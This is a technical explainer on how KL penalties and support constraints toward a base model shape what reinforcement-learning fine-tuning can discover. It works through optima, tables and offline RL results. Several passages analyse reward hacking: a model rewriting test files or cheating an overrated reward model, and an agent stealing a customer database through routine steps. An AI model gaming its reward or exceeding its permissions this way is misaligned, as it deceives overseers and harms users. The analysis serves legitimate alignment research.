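# Whether Divergence Penalties to a Base Model Limit What Fine-Tuning Can Discover

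## What it means to keep a fine-tuned model close to its base model

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already write text. Developers use it to make models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems, write working code or refuse dangerous requests. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Many developers also subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model drifts from the version they started with. This is usually the KL penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

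A penalty on divergence from the base model might stop a fine-tuned model from learning anything the base model did not already do. That could block useful behaviour, such as finding a new proof, as well as harmful behaviour, such as finding a new way to cheat. Whether this happens depends a good deal on what the penalty measures.

### Probabilities and rewards

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The version of GPT-2 used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A sampling program draws one token at random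 according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.04. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. If every token in a thousand-token response has probability 0.9, the response has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶, even though none of its tokens is surprising.

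Researchers call a model a policy when they view it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Fine-tuning starts from the base model, also called the reference policy, and the penalty measures how far the fine-tuned model has moved from it. Despite its name, the base model is most often one that developers have already tuned to follow instructions rather than a raw pretrained model, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

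In each round of reinforcement learning, the algorithm samples several responses to a prompt from the current policy and collects a reward for each. It then uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters. For problems with checkable answers, *ReSyn* (2026) describes this as making correct solutions more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Only sampled responses receive rewards, so the rewards don't directly change the probability of a response that is never sampled. That probability may still change, because the same parameters determine the probabilities of all responses.

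In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a reward model, a second network that learns to predict people's preferences. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a passage and trained the reward model on their picks. Five thousand picks were enough to teach GPT-2 a cheerful style. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a function that checks whether the answer is right. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with such a function. For a mathematics problem, the function may compare the final answer with a known one, and for a program, it may run a test suite.

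A reward model imitates human judgement and will be wrong in places. A checker removes that source of error, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a program can still pass weak tests without being correct. A model can also train on both kinds of reward. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained first on rule-based rewards and later on preference rewards as well.

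### KL divergence

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses y. It is the average, over responses drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable P makes them than Q does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise.

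*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a case with only two possible responses, one wrong and one right. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training moves the policy to 0.5 and 0.5. The divergence of the policy from the base model, KL(policy || base model), is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. This is the reverse KL, which the standard penalty uses. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, KL(base model || policy), which is about 0.37 nats, so the order matters.

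| Base model | Policy | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.5, 0.5 | 6.21 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 0 | 0.11 | infinite |

Reverse KL is high when the policy often does something the base model rarely does, and infinite when the base model gives that behaviour no probability. It rises very little when the policy stops doing something the base model did. Forward KL is infinite if the policy gives no probability to something the base model does, but it barely rises when the policy adds a new behaviour. Reverse KL, the direction in common use, is therefore the one that penalises discovery. The penalty grows only logarithmically as the new behaviour gets rarer under the base model. The right answer is 100,000 times rarer under the base model in the second row than in the first,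 but the penalty is only about twelve times as large.

The KL penalty subtracts β times the reverse KL from the reward, where β is a weight the developer picks. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the base model. The policy that best trades reward against divergence has an exact formula, which reweights the base model's probabilities. Developers can also choose a target divergence and adjust β during training to stay near it, as Ziegler and colleagues did with a target of 10 nats for the cheerful style. A KL budget is a fixed ceiling on the divergence of a whole response.

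A fixed KL budget allows less drift per token, on average, in a longer response. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state that the KL of the whole response equals the expected sum of the KLs at each token, over responses sampled from the policy. A drift of 0.01 nats per token therefore comes to 10 nats over a thousand tokens. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats for a 24-token continuation, a generous budget of roughly 0.4 nats per token. The same budget spread evenly over a long chain of reasoning would be very tight, though a policy could also stay close to the base model at most tokens and diverge at a few decisive ones.

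Training code can also penalise the two quantities differently. An early token affects everything after it, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that a whole-response penalty penalises each token for the divergence of the tokens that follow, while a per-token penalty counts only the current token. Tang and Munos found that several open-source projects compute only the per-token part. They also found that one popular way of estimating the KL, when differentiated as a loss, reduces the KL in the opposite direction, with the two models swapped. Another yields a gradient that averages to zero, so it does not keep the model close to its base. Readers therefore cannot tell what the code did from a write-up that mentions only "a KL penalty".

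### Where the penalty came from

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used a KL penalty to fine-tune networks that wrote melodies and the text codes of molecules. The rewards came from rules of music theory and measures of how drug-like a molecule was. The researchers did not trust these hand-made rewards to capture everything that mattered, so they penalised divergence from a fixed copy of the network trained on real data. They did this to preserve what the network had learned from the data and to keep its output varied.

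Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to English prose with a learned reward. They used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, which the people judging style were not asked to check, and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model's scores were valid. Without the penalty, the model found strings that the reward model scored highly but no person would want, such as "These These These sound flowed instantly".

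The same paper describes a coding error that reversed the sign of the reward but left the pull towards natural language intact. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned overnight to write only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. Staying close to the base model kept its writing fluent but did not prevent the change in content.

Lambert describes the divergence penalty as the most popular restraint of its kind in RLHF as of 2026, although many recipes for reasoning models now omit it.

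### Limits on the size of a step

Another common limit discourages large changes from a recent version of the model rather than from the base model. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of samples and makes several updates on it. For each action, which in a language model is a token, PPO computes the ratio of its new probability to its probability under the policy that produced the batch. With a typical setting, raising that ratio above 1.2 for a good action or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one brings no further gain in the training objective. The updated policy then becomes the point of comparison for the next batch.

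Because the comparison point moves, limiting each update does not limit the total change. A token with a probability of one in a million can reach one in two after 72 rounds of 20 per cent growth, without any round exceeding the clipping range. A penalty to a fixed base model would measure the whole change. Schulman and colleagues also tested a forward KL penalty, but it too compared each update with the previous policy. Training recipes can include both clipping and a penalty to a reference model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the clipping range and the strength of the KL penalty as separate settings. The two become more similar when developers periodically replace the reference with the latest policy, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports doing.

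### Support, and why it needs a cutoff

The support of a model is the set of responses, or of next steps, to which it gives more than zero probability. The exponential of a finite score is never zero, so, as Wu and colleagues note, a softmax with no tokens masked out gives positive probability to every token and therefore to every finite response that the generation rules permit. These responses include gibberish and every correct proof that fits the length limit. Requiring a fine-tuned language model to stay within its base model's support therefore excludes none of them.

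*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) contrasts neural networks with older n-gram models, which count how often one word follows a given phrase and, without correction, assign zero probability to any continuation they have not seen. Neural models give unseen continuations some probability, because their training loss grows without bound as the probability of a word that does occur approaches zero.

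"Outside the support" is meaningful only relative to a small cutoff ε. The threshold support is the set of responses, answers or steps whose probability exceeds ε. Hewitt and colleagues study this rule for single tokens, with cutoffs such as 0.0003. They also show that a cutoff low enough to admit every reasonable continuation can be impractically small, as it is after the word "The", which has thousands of them. A cutoff works even less well for single long responses, because an entirely ordinary one may have a probability of 10⁻⁴⁶. Wu and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to the total probability of all correct responses to a question. This total still has to be estimated by sampling. If 8,192 attempts at a question all fail, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of success per attempt is below about 0.00037, but not that it is zero.

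A support constraint confines the policy to the base model's support or threshold support but allows any probabilities within it. A distribution constraint, such as the KL penalty, keeps the probabilities themselves near the base model's. In the earlier example, the base model gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A support constraint with a cutoff of 0.01 lets the policy put all its probability on the rarer response without penalty, whereas the KL penalty for doing so is β times 2.3 nats.

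### Three kinds of novel behaviour

People who ask whether fine-tuning can discover anything new may have any of three things in mind.

A behaviour is impossible under the base model only if its probability is exactly zero. An ordinary softmax gives every behaviour some probability, but developers can use a mask to set some probabilities to zero. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes a training method that, at each step, keeps just enough of the most likely tokens to reach a set share of the probability and masks the rest. A policy under that mask cannot write anything that begins with a masked token, whether it is the odd substitution needed to start a proof or a command that deletes a company's backups.

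Far more behaviour is possible but too rare to be sampled. A base model might produce a correct solution to a hard olympiad problem once in ten million attempts, and a program that fools the grader by rewriting the test file just as rarely. Training that draws a few dozen samples per problem will almost certainly sample neither. This happens in practice. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes difficult questions on which no sampled attempt succeeds, and notes that DAPO, a well-known algorithm, drops them.

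A fine-tuned model may also combine familiar steps in a new way. It may solve an open problem by applying a familiar trick from number theory and a standard lemma about graphs, one after the other. A model acting as an agent on a computer may steal a customer database by reading a configuration file, compressing a folder and uploading an archive, all routine operations. Suppose that such a plan takes ten choices and that the base model makes each, given the ones before, with probability 0.1. Every choice clears a per-step cutoff of 0.05, so a support constraint on steps permits the plan. But the whole plan has a probability of one in ten billion, and a policy that always carried it out would diverge from the base model by 23 nats. Whether the plan counts as close to the base model therefore depends on whether one measures individual steps or the whole plan.

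Any such constraint can therefore be judged by whether it blocks useful discoveries and whether it blocks harmful ones. A developer would want it to block only the harmful ones, but the KL formula and the cutoff ε both compare probabilities, and neither can distinguish a proof from a theft. If a constraint does affect the two differently, the reason must lie in the reward or in what the base model was already likely to do. The constraint may also make little difference, because training without any penalty would have missed both the proof and the theft if neither ever came up in the samples.

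## What a KL penalty and a support constraint allow at the optimum

The policy that maximizes a KL-penalized objective has an exact formula, so we can work out what the penalty would rule out even if training worked perfectly. If this optimal policy makes some discovery and a trained model does not, the penalty's effect on the optimum cannot explain the failure.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

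For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives response y, π(y) the policy's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π || π₀).

The reward r(y) equals β times the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so it can move inside the logarithm of the KL term:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] ).

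The quantity in square brackets is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z, gives one that does:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π || π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the only policy that reaches the maximum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this derivation and adds that if a model cannot represent π\* exactly, the best policy it can represent is the one that minimizes KL(π || π\*).

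The best policy is therefore the base model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A response with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability however large its reward, but this matters only where developers have masked out some outputs.

The formula also limits how much a possible response's probability can rise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each multiplier lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is the average multiplier over the base model's responses, so it lies in the same range. The best policy therefore cannot raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of exp(1/β). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) gives both bounds for rewards with any maximum. Researchers call the largest factor by which a policy raises any response's probability its coverage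 coefficient, so the best policy's coverage coefficient is at most exp(1/β).

The ceiling is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1, and about 485 million when β is 0.05. It is about 10⁴³⁴ when β is 0.001, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) describes as a common setting. A thousand-token response has a probability of about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ if each token has a probability of 0.37, so a penalty of this strength on the whole response rules out very few responses of moderate length. The scale of the reward matters as much as β does. Rewards from 0 to 10 with β = 1 give the same best policy as rewards from 0 to 1 with β = 0.1.

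This ceiling applies to text generation, where choosing a token always adds that token to the text. An agent's actions, however, can have random results. When a promising action turns out badly, the best policy may favour another rare action, so the factors multiply. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, shows that the argument for the ceiling fails in this setting and proves a weaker bound.

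### A one-in-a-million behaviour

Suppose that a checker gives a reward of 1 to any correct solution of a hard problem and 0 to everything else, and that the base model solves the problem once in a million attempts. With p for this base success rate, the best policy succeeds with probability

p · exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

| β | Largest possible increase | Best policy's success rate | KL divergence from base model (nats) |
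|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 0.00027% | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 2.2% | 0.19 |
| 0.072 | about 1 million times | about 50% | 6.2 |
| 0.067 | about 3 million times | about 76% | 10 |
| 0.05 | 485 million times | 99.8% | 13.8 |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 takes the behaviour from rare to nearly certain. Success and failure are equally likely at β = 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 0.072, where the largest possible increase just offsets the behaviour's rarity. The change is abrupt because the odds of success grow exponentially with 1/β. Always solving the problem would incur a penalty of 13.8β, which is 1.38 at β = 0.1, more than the reward of 1, but only 0.69 at β = 0.05.

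13.8 nats is the natural logarithm of a million. Dymetman shows more generally that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the smallest KL divergence from the base model for a policy that always succeeds is the negative logarithm of the base model's success rate. He also notes that the same β has very different effects on different base models. For a target success rate of 90 per cent, β should be 0.45 if the base model succeeds half the time and 0.23 if it succeeds one time in ten. By the same formula, it should be about 0.062 for the one-in-a-million problem.

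A developer may set a KL budget instead of a penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) explains that for any budget that binds, some penalty weight leads to the same best policy. On this problem, Ziegler and colleagues' budget of 10 nats corresponds to a β of about 0.067 and would allow a success rate of about 76 per cent.

The matching β depends on the problem, though, so a fixed budget and a fixed penalty have different effects as the behaviour becomes rarer. If the base success rate were one in a trillion, a 10-nat budget would still allow a success rate of 39 per cent, while the best policy under a penalty with β = 0.067 would succeed about three times in a million. The budget limits only an average, so a policy can stay within it by doing something extremely unusual some of the time and behaving like the base model otherwise.

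All these figures would be the same if the one-in-a-million behaviour were a trick that fooled the checker.

### The same behaviour under a support constraint

Under a support constraint, the best policy puts all its probability on the permitted responses with the highest reward. If the constraint excludes only responses to which the base model assigns zero probability, the policy may produce the one-in-a-million solution every time without penalty.

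If the threshold is one in ten thousand and applies to the total probability of all correct solutions, the same constraint rules out the behaviour entirely. The success rate falls to zero, slightly below the base model's.

| Base model's success rate | KL penalty, β = 0.1 | KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 10-nat budget | Exact support | Threshold of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a thousand | 95.7% | over 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
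| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | 76% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.000002% | 0.05% | 39% | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither constraint is always stricter. For a behaviour with a base probability of one in a thousand, the threshold imposes no limit, while a KL penalty with β = 0.2 limits the optimal policy to using it 13 per cent of the time. For the one-in-a-million behaviour, even the fairly strong penalty at β = 0.1 allows more than the threshold does. The threshold depends only on the behaviour's base probability, while the KL penalty also depends on how often the tuned policy uses the behaviour, and a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

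The effect of a support constraint also depends on whether it applies to single steps or whole plans. The ten-step plan described earlier, with a total probability of one in ten billion, passes a threshold on each step, but a threshold of one in ten thousand on the whole plan would forbid it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05 on the whole plan, the optimal policy would produce it about 4.6 per cent of the time if nothing else earned a reward. Someone who wants a model to find new combinations of known techniques might therefore prefer a support constraint on steps.

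A support constraint also does not reward variety. If a problem has a thousand correct solutions above the threshold, a policy that always writes the same one is as good as a policy that uses them all. The KL penalty breaks such ties in favour of solutions to which the base model gave higher probability.

### When the base model already has an easier answer

In the example, only the one-in-a-million behaviour earned a reward, but problems often have both an ordinary solution and a novel one. Suppose the base model finds the ordinary solution one time in ten and the novel one once in a million, and the checker gives both a reward of 1. The formula multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so whatever the value of β, the ordinary solution remains 100,000 times as likely as the novel one. As β falls towards zero, the policy's success rate approaches 100%, but it uses the novel solution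 in only about one attempt in 100,000.

GX-Chen and colleagues state the general result that, when rewards are equal, KL-regularised training never raises the probability of a rare correct response relative to a common one at its optimum. Dymetman describes the limit as the "filtered model", which is the base model with all its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the right ones unchanged. Weakening the penalty cannot make the novel solution more likely relative to other correct ones here. Removing the penalty would not favour it either, because every policy that always answers correctly would then be tied for best, including one that never uses the novel method.

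This changes when the reward distinguishes the two solutions. Suppose the novel one earns 1 and the ordinary one 0.5. By GX-Chen and colleagues' rule, the best policy is equally likely to produce either when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability under the base model, which is 0.5/ln(100,000), or about 0.043. With any smaller β, the novel solution is more likely. Whether a KL penalty allows a discovery at the optimum thus depends on how much better the discovery scores than what the base model already does.

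*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains why the penalty works by treating the formula as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief given evidence. The base model is the prior belief, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for a response, and the best policy is the revised belief. In the one-in-a-million example, the prior odds are nearly a million to one against success. With β = 0.1, the reward counts as evidence of 22,026 to one in favour, which leaves odds of about 45 to one against. A response with a prior of exactly zero stays impossible, because no amount of evidence can revise that prior.

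Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned with diversity. They argued that a model that maximises reward alone ends up writing only the highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They credited the KL penalty with preventing this collapse and preserving the fluency and variety of the original model.

GX-Chen and colleagues replied, in effect, that the best policy under a KL penalty can itself have almost no variety. If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the best policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, a factor of about 10⁴³. The algebra in both papers is correct. The penalty keeps every response possible, as Korbak and colleagues' argument implies, but at that strength it leaves the slightly worse response too unlikely ever to be seen. A KL penalty therefore preserves diversity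 only if β is large compared with the differences in reward.

To test their analysis, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with full reward for either answer. They used several values of β and several random seeds, and in all but one run the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. Most runs settled on 1, which the base model had preferred. The formula predicts that training should preserve the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. It can therefore explain the collapse to a single answer only if that ratio was already very lopsided, and it can't explain any run that settled on 2, so part of the collapse must have come from the training process.

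The same researchers propose Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. It picks a good response that is likely under the base model and gives every other good response a bonus equal to β times the difference between the two responses' log probabilities under that model. In the example with two solutions and β = 0.05, the novel one would receive a bonus of about 0.58, just enough to offset its lower probability under the base model. Many runs on the integer task then produced 1s and 2s about equally often. The gain was modest in a drug-design task, where the model found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules instead of 6,569 on one of two reward functions. Although the bonus can only go to responses that appear in the training samples, the method shows that the optimum under a KL penalty need not favour the good answers that are most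 likely under the base model.

### When the reward is wrong

The formula raises the probability of overrated responses in the same way as good ones. Suppose a reward model scores a bad response 0.5 too high. The best policy multiplies that response's probability by an extra exp(0.5/β) relative to correctly scored responses, which is a factor of 148 at β = 0.1 and 22,026 at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact expression for the resulting loss of true reward, in which the reward model's error is divided by the penalty weight inside an exponential. Lowering β to make a rare proof more likely therefore also amplifies the effect of the reward model's errors.

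The base model's ordinary behaviour can offer some protection against cheating. Suppose an honest solution has a base probability of one in ten and a reward of 0.9, while a cheat has a base probability of one in a million and a reward that the reward model slightly overrates at 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy still makes the honest solution about 37,000 times as likely as the cheat. The cheat becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.0087, and at β = 0.001 the best policy almost always cheats. If the base model had no honest solution, the cheat would be like the one-in-a-million behaviour above, and β = 0.05 would be enough to make it nearly certain.

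The penalty favours a rare behaviour that scores far better than anything familiar over one that scores only a little better. It can therefore block a harmful discovery and allow a useful one when the useful one has the much larger scoring advantage. But it does not distinguish a real solution from a cheat that earns full marks on a problem the model cannot otherwise solve.

### Other ways to measure divergence

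Other divergences lead to quite different best policies. The forward KL penalises the policy for dropping old behaviour. If the policy adopts the one-in-a-million behaviour with probability s, the total probability of all other behaviour falls to 1 − s, and the forward KL is almost exactly ln(1/(1 − s)). Maximising reward minus β times this divergence gives a best success rate of 1 − β, or 90 per cent at β = 0.1.

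GX-Chen and colleagues derive the general optimum under a forward KL penalty and find that it can give positive probability to responses that are impossible under the base model, provided they earn a higher reward than any possible response. In the example, the optimal policy would adopt a behaviour 90 per cent of the time even though its base probability is exactly zero. At the optimum, a forward KL penalty therefore does not prevent the discovery of new behaviours, including harmful ones. Like a reverse KL penalty, it leaves the base model's probability ratios unchanged among possible responses with equal rewards.

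The chi-squared divergence is much harsher on novelty. It is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the ratio π(y)/π₀(y), minus 1. Because it contains the ratio itself where the KL contains the logarithm, certainty on a one-in-a-million behaviour costs about a million, compared with 13.8 under KL. (Some definitions halve the figure, which only rescales β.)

| Penalty | Cost of always doing it | Best success rate, β = 0.1 | Best success rate, β = 0.05 | Best success rate if impossible under the base model, β = 0.1 |
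|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 13.8 | 2.2% | 99.8% | 0 |
| Forward KL | infinite | 90% | 95% | 90% |
| Chi-squared | about 1,000,000 | 0.0006% | 0.0011% | 0 |

A developer using a chi-squared penalty would have to reduce β to about one millionth to give the behaviour even odds. Huang and colleagues combined this divergence with KL in a training method meant to withstand errors in the reward model. A reward model trained on the base model's responses is most reliable on similar responses, and they prove that the chi-squared divergence limits how much its accuracy can deteriorate on others. Their combined penalty caps the factor by which any response's probability can increase at about 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05 the cap is 21, compared with 485 million under KL alone. If a brilliant proof and a cheat that the reward model overrates are equally rare under the base model, the cap keeps both rare.

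At the other extreme, total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so a change of a given size counts the same however rare the behaviour was.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Everything so far describes the policy that a perfect optimiser would find. Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and observe that either can fail without the other. The failure to approximate the target is large in practice.

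Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the best policy's gain in average reward equals the penalty weight β times the sum of the reverse and forward KL divergences. For the one-in-a-million problem at β = 0.05, the gain is 0.05 × (13.77 + 6.19), or 0.998, which agrees with the success rate found earlier. They also show how to estimate the gain before training by scoring samples from the base model and weighting each by exp(r(y)/β).

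They then compared this theoretical limit with the reward that actual methods achieved on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving safe answers to harmful prompts. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit at every KL divergence tested. The training methods PPO, GRPO (which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt) and DPO (which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses) fell well short of the limit at a given KL divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings. Their KL divergence from the base model was therefore not what limited their reward on these tasks.

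Such estimates can miss rare behaviour. The researchers computed their limit from 10,000 samples per prompt. If a behaviour occurs on average once in a million samples, a set of that size has only a 1 per cent chance of containing an example. Without one, the estimated possible gain would be zero, although the best policy at β = 0.05 succeeds almost every time.

A model may also be unable to represent the best policy. Dymetman built a case small enough to compute exactly, with a vocabulary of three tokens and sequences of length three. A sequence counts as correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. The best policy for a small β would keep all nine in roughly the base model's proportions, but the trained model could condition only on the previous token, so it could not use the first token when choosing the last. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of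 its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token in all three positions. At β = 0.1 it put 97 per cent on one of them. Dymetman then let the model condition on both earlier tokens, which allowed it to represent the best policy, but training from the base model at small β still collapsed. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, so the outcome depended on the path that training took.

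Training can narrow a model's answers even without a penalty. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses an idealised model of training with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL term. If one correct solution starts out even slightly more probable than the others, it ends up with all the probability. This concentration comes entirely from how the updates compound, since every policy that is always correct gets the same reward.

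For the one-in-a-million solution, the more basic obstacle is finding it at all. Training that starts from the base model and draws 64 samples a round would take about 15,600 rounds on average to reach its first success. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) relates the amount of search needed to the quality of the base model. Until that first success, every sample on the problem earns a reward of zero, so the rewards give the policy no direction in which to improve, even at β = 0.05, where the best policy would solve the problem 99.8 per cent of the time.

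## What offline reinforcement learning found about support and distribution constraints

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from a fixed dataset, without letting it try anything new. It suits settings such as driving and medicine, where experiments are expensive or dangerous. Researchers have compared support constraints with distribution constraints directly, mostly on simulated robots. They use both because a learner's estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data.

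### Why unseen actions look good

The dataset is a long list of steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the state that came next. The policy that produced the data, called the behaviour policy, has the role that the base model has in fine-tuning. Many methods learn a value estimate Q(s, a), which predicts the total future reward after action a in state s and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. Training moves each estimate towards

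r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′.

The data contain no outcome for many of those actions, so the network extrapolates from similar ones. Some of the resulting values are too low and others too high, and taking the maximum favours the overestimates. The inflated value then enters the target for the previous state, and from there the target for the state before that. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 4 adds 3.96 one step earlier and can still add 1.46 a hundred steps earlier. An offline learner can't correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and receiving a poor reward, as an agent that could act would.

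*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) tested SAC, a standard algorithm, on expert data from a simulated running robot. The learned policy's returns were negative while SAC's value estimates were enormous, and more data did not fix this. By contrast, standard algorithms often did well on data from a policy that acted at random, because such data cover every action.

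### A cutoff on actions

Kumar and colleagues' remedy was to ignore actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes. If b(a|s) is the behaviour policy's probability of action a in state s, they allow only the policies in the set

Π_ε = { π : π(a|s) = 0 whenever b(a|s) < ε }.

This is a threshold support constraint on single actions.

They also prove an error bound for learning with any restricted set of policies Π. The eventual gap between the learned policy's value and the best possible value is at most

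γ/(1−γ)² · C(Π) · δ + α(Π)/(1−γ).

Here δ is the largest average error of a single update under any permitted policy. C(Π) measures how much more often those policies can visit a state than it appears in the data. α(Π) is the value lost in one update by excluding the best policy, and is zero if that policy is permitted.

Lowering ε admits more policies, which raises C(Π) and lowers α(Π). Suppose the data contain 1,000 visits to some state. Action A appears 600 times and is worth 1, B appears 300 times and is worth 2, and C appears 98 times and is worth 5. Action D appears twice and is worth 0, but both trials happened to end well, so the learner estimates its value at 8. It estimates the other three values correctly.

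| Cutoff ε | Permitted actions | Highest estimate | True value of that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | A | 1 |
| 0.2 | A, B | B | 2 |
| 0.05 | A, B, C | C | 5 |
| 0.001 | A, B, C, D | D | 0 |

For the set Π_ε, Kumar and colleagues prove that C(Π_ε) is at most C(b) · [1 + γ(1−ε) / ((1−γ) · f(ε))], where C(b) is the value for the behaviour policy alone and f(ε) is how often the rarest state reachable through permitted actions appears in the data. f(ε) matters because a series of unusual but permitted actions can lead to states that barely appear in the data. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and f(ε) = 0.001, the factor in square brackets is about 94,000. The bound shows the trade-off in changing ε, but it is far too loose to predict how well a robot will walk.

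### Copying a near-uniform policy

Kumar and colleagues argue that matching the behaviour policy's distribution is needlessly strict. If that policy chooses almost uniformly among its actions, a learner that has to match it will also act almost at random, even when the best action is clear from the data. A support constraint lets the learner take the best action every time. With ten equally likely actions, this gives a KL divergence from the behaviour policy of 2.3 nats at each step.

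The example counts against tight matching more than against KL penalties in general. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that a KL penalty towards a uniform policy equals SAC's bonus for randomness, up to a constant. SAC can learn skilled behaviour when it is free to act, and only a large β would make the policy nearly random.

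Kumar and colleagues' practical algorithm, BEAR, only approximates the set Π_ε. It limits the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be computed from samples. With only a few samples, MMD barely distinguishes the behaviour policy from a uniform policy over the same actions, so it works as a rough test of support.

The BEAR experiments used simulated robots, with a million steps of data from random, half-trained or near-optimal policies. The main comparison was with BCQ, an earlier method that chooses among slightly adjusted samples from an imitation of the behaviour policy. BEAR beat BCQ by a wide margin on the half-trained data. BCQ often did about as well as plain imitation, and KL-control, which uses a KL penalty like the one in RLHF, usually did no better than imitation. BCQ did well on near-optimal data and badly on random data, while BEAR did well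 on both.

The researchers also replaced MMD with KL inside BEAR. On data from a partly trained policy, the KL version learned faster for the HalfCheetah robot but failed badly for Hopper and Walker2d, where its value estimates tended to diverge. Extensive tuning made it stable on those two, but it still scored below the MMD version.

### When the choice of divergence made little difference

Later the same year, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) found instead, in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that KL, MMD and Wasserstein distance all performed about equally well. Their framework, BRAC, let them change one part of an algorithm at a time. They tested it on four simulated robots with five datasets each, and searched over six learning rates and five penalty strengths for every variant. They also briefly tried two divergences designed for matching support and saw no clear benefit.

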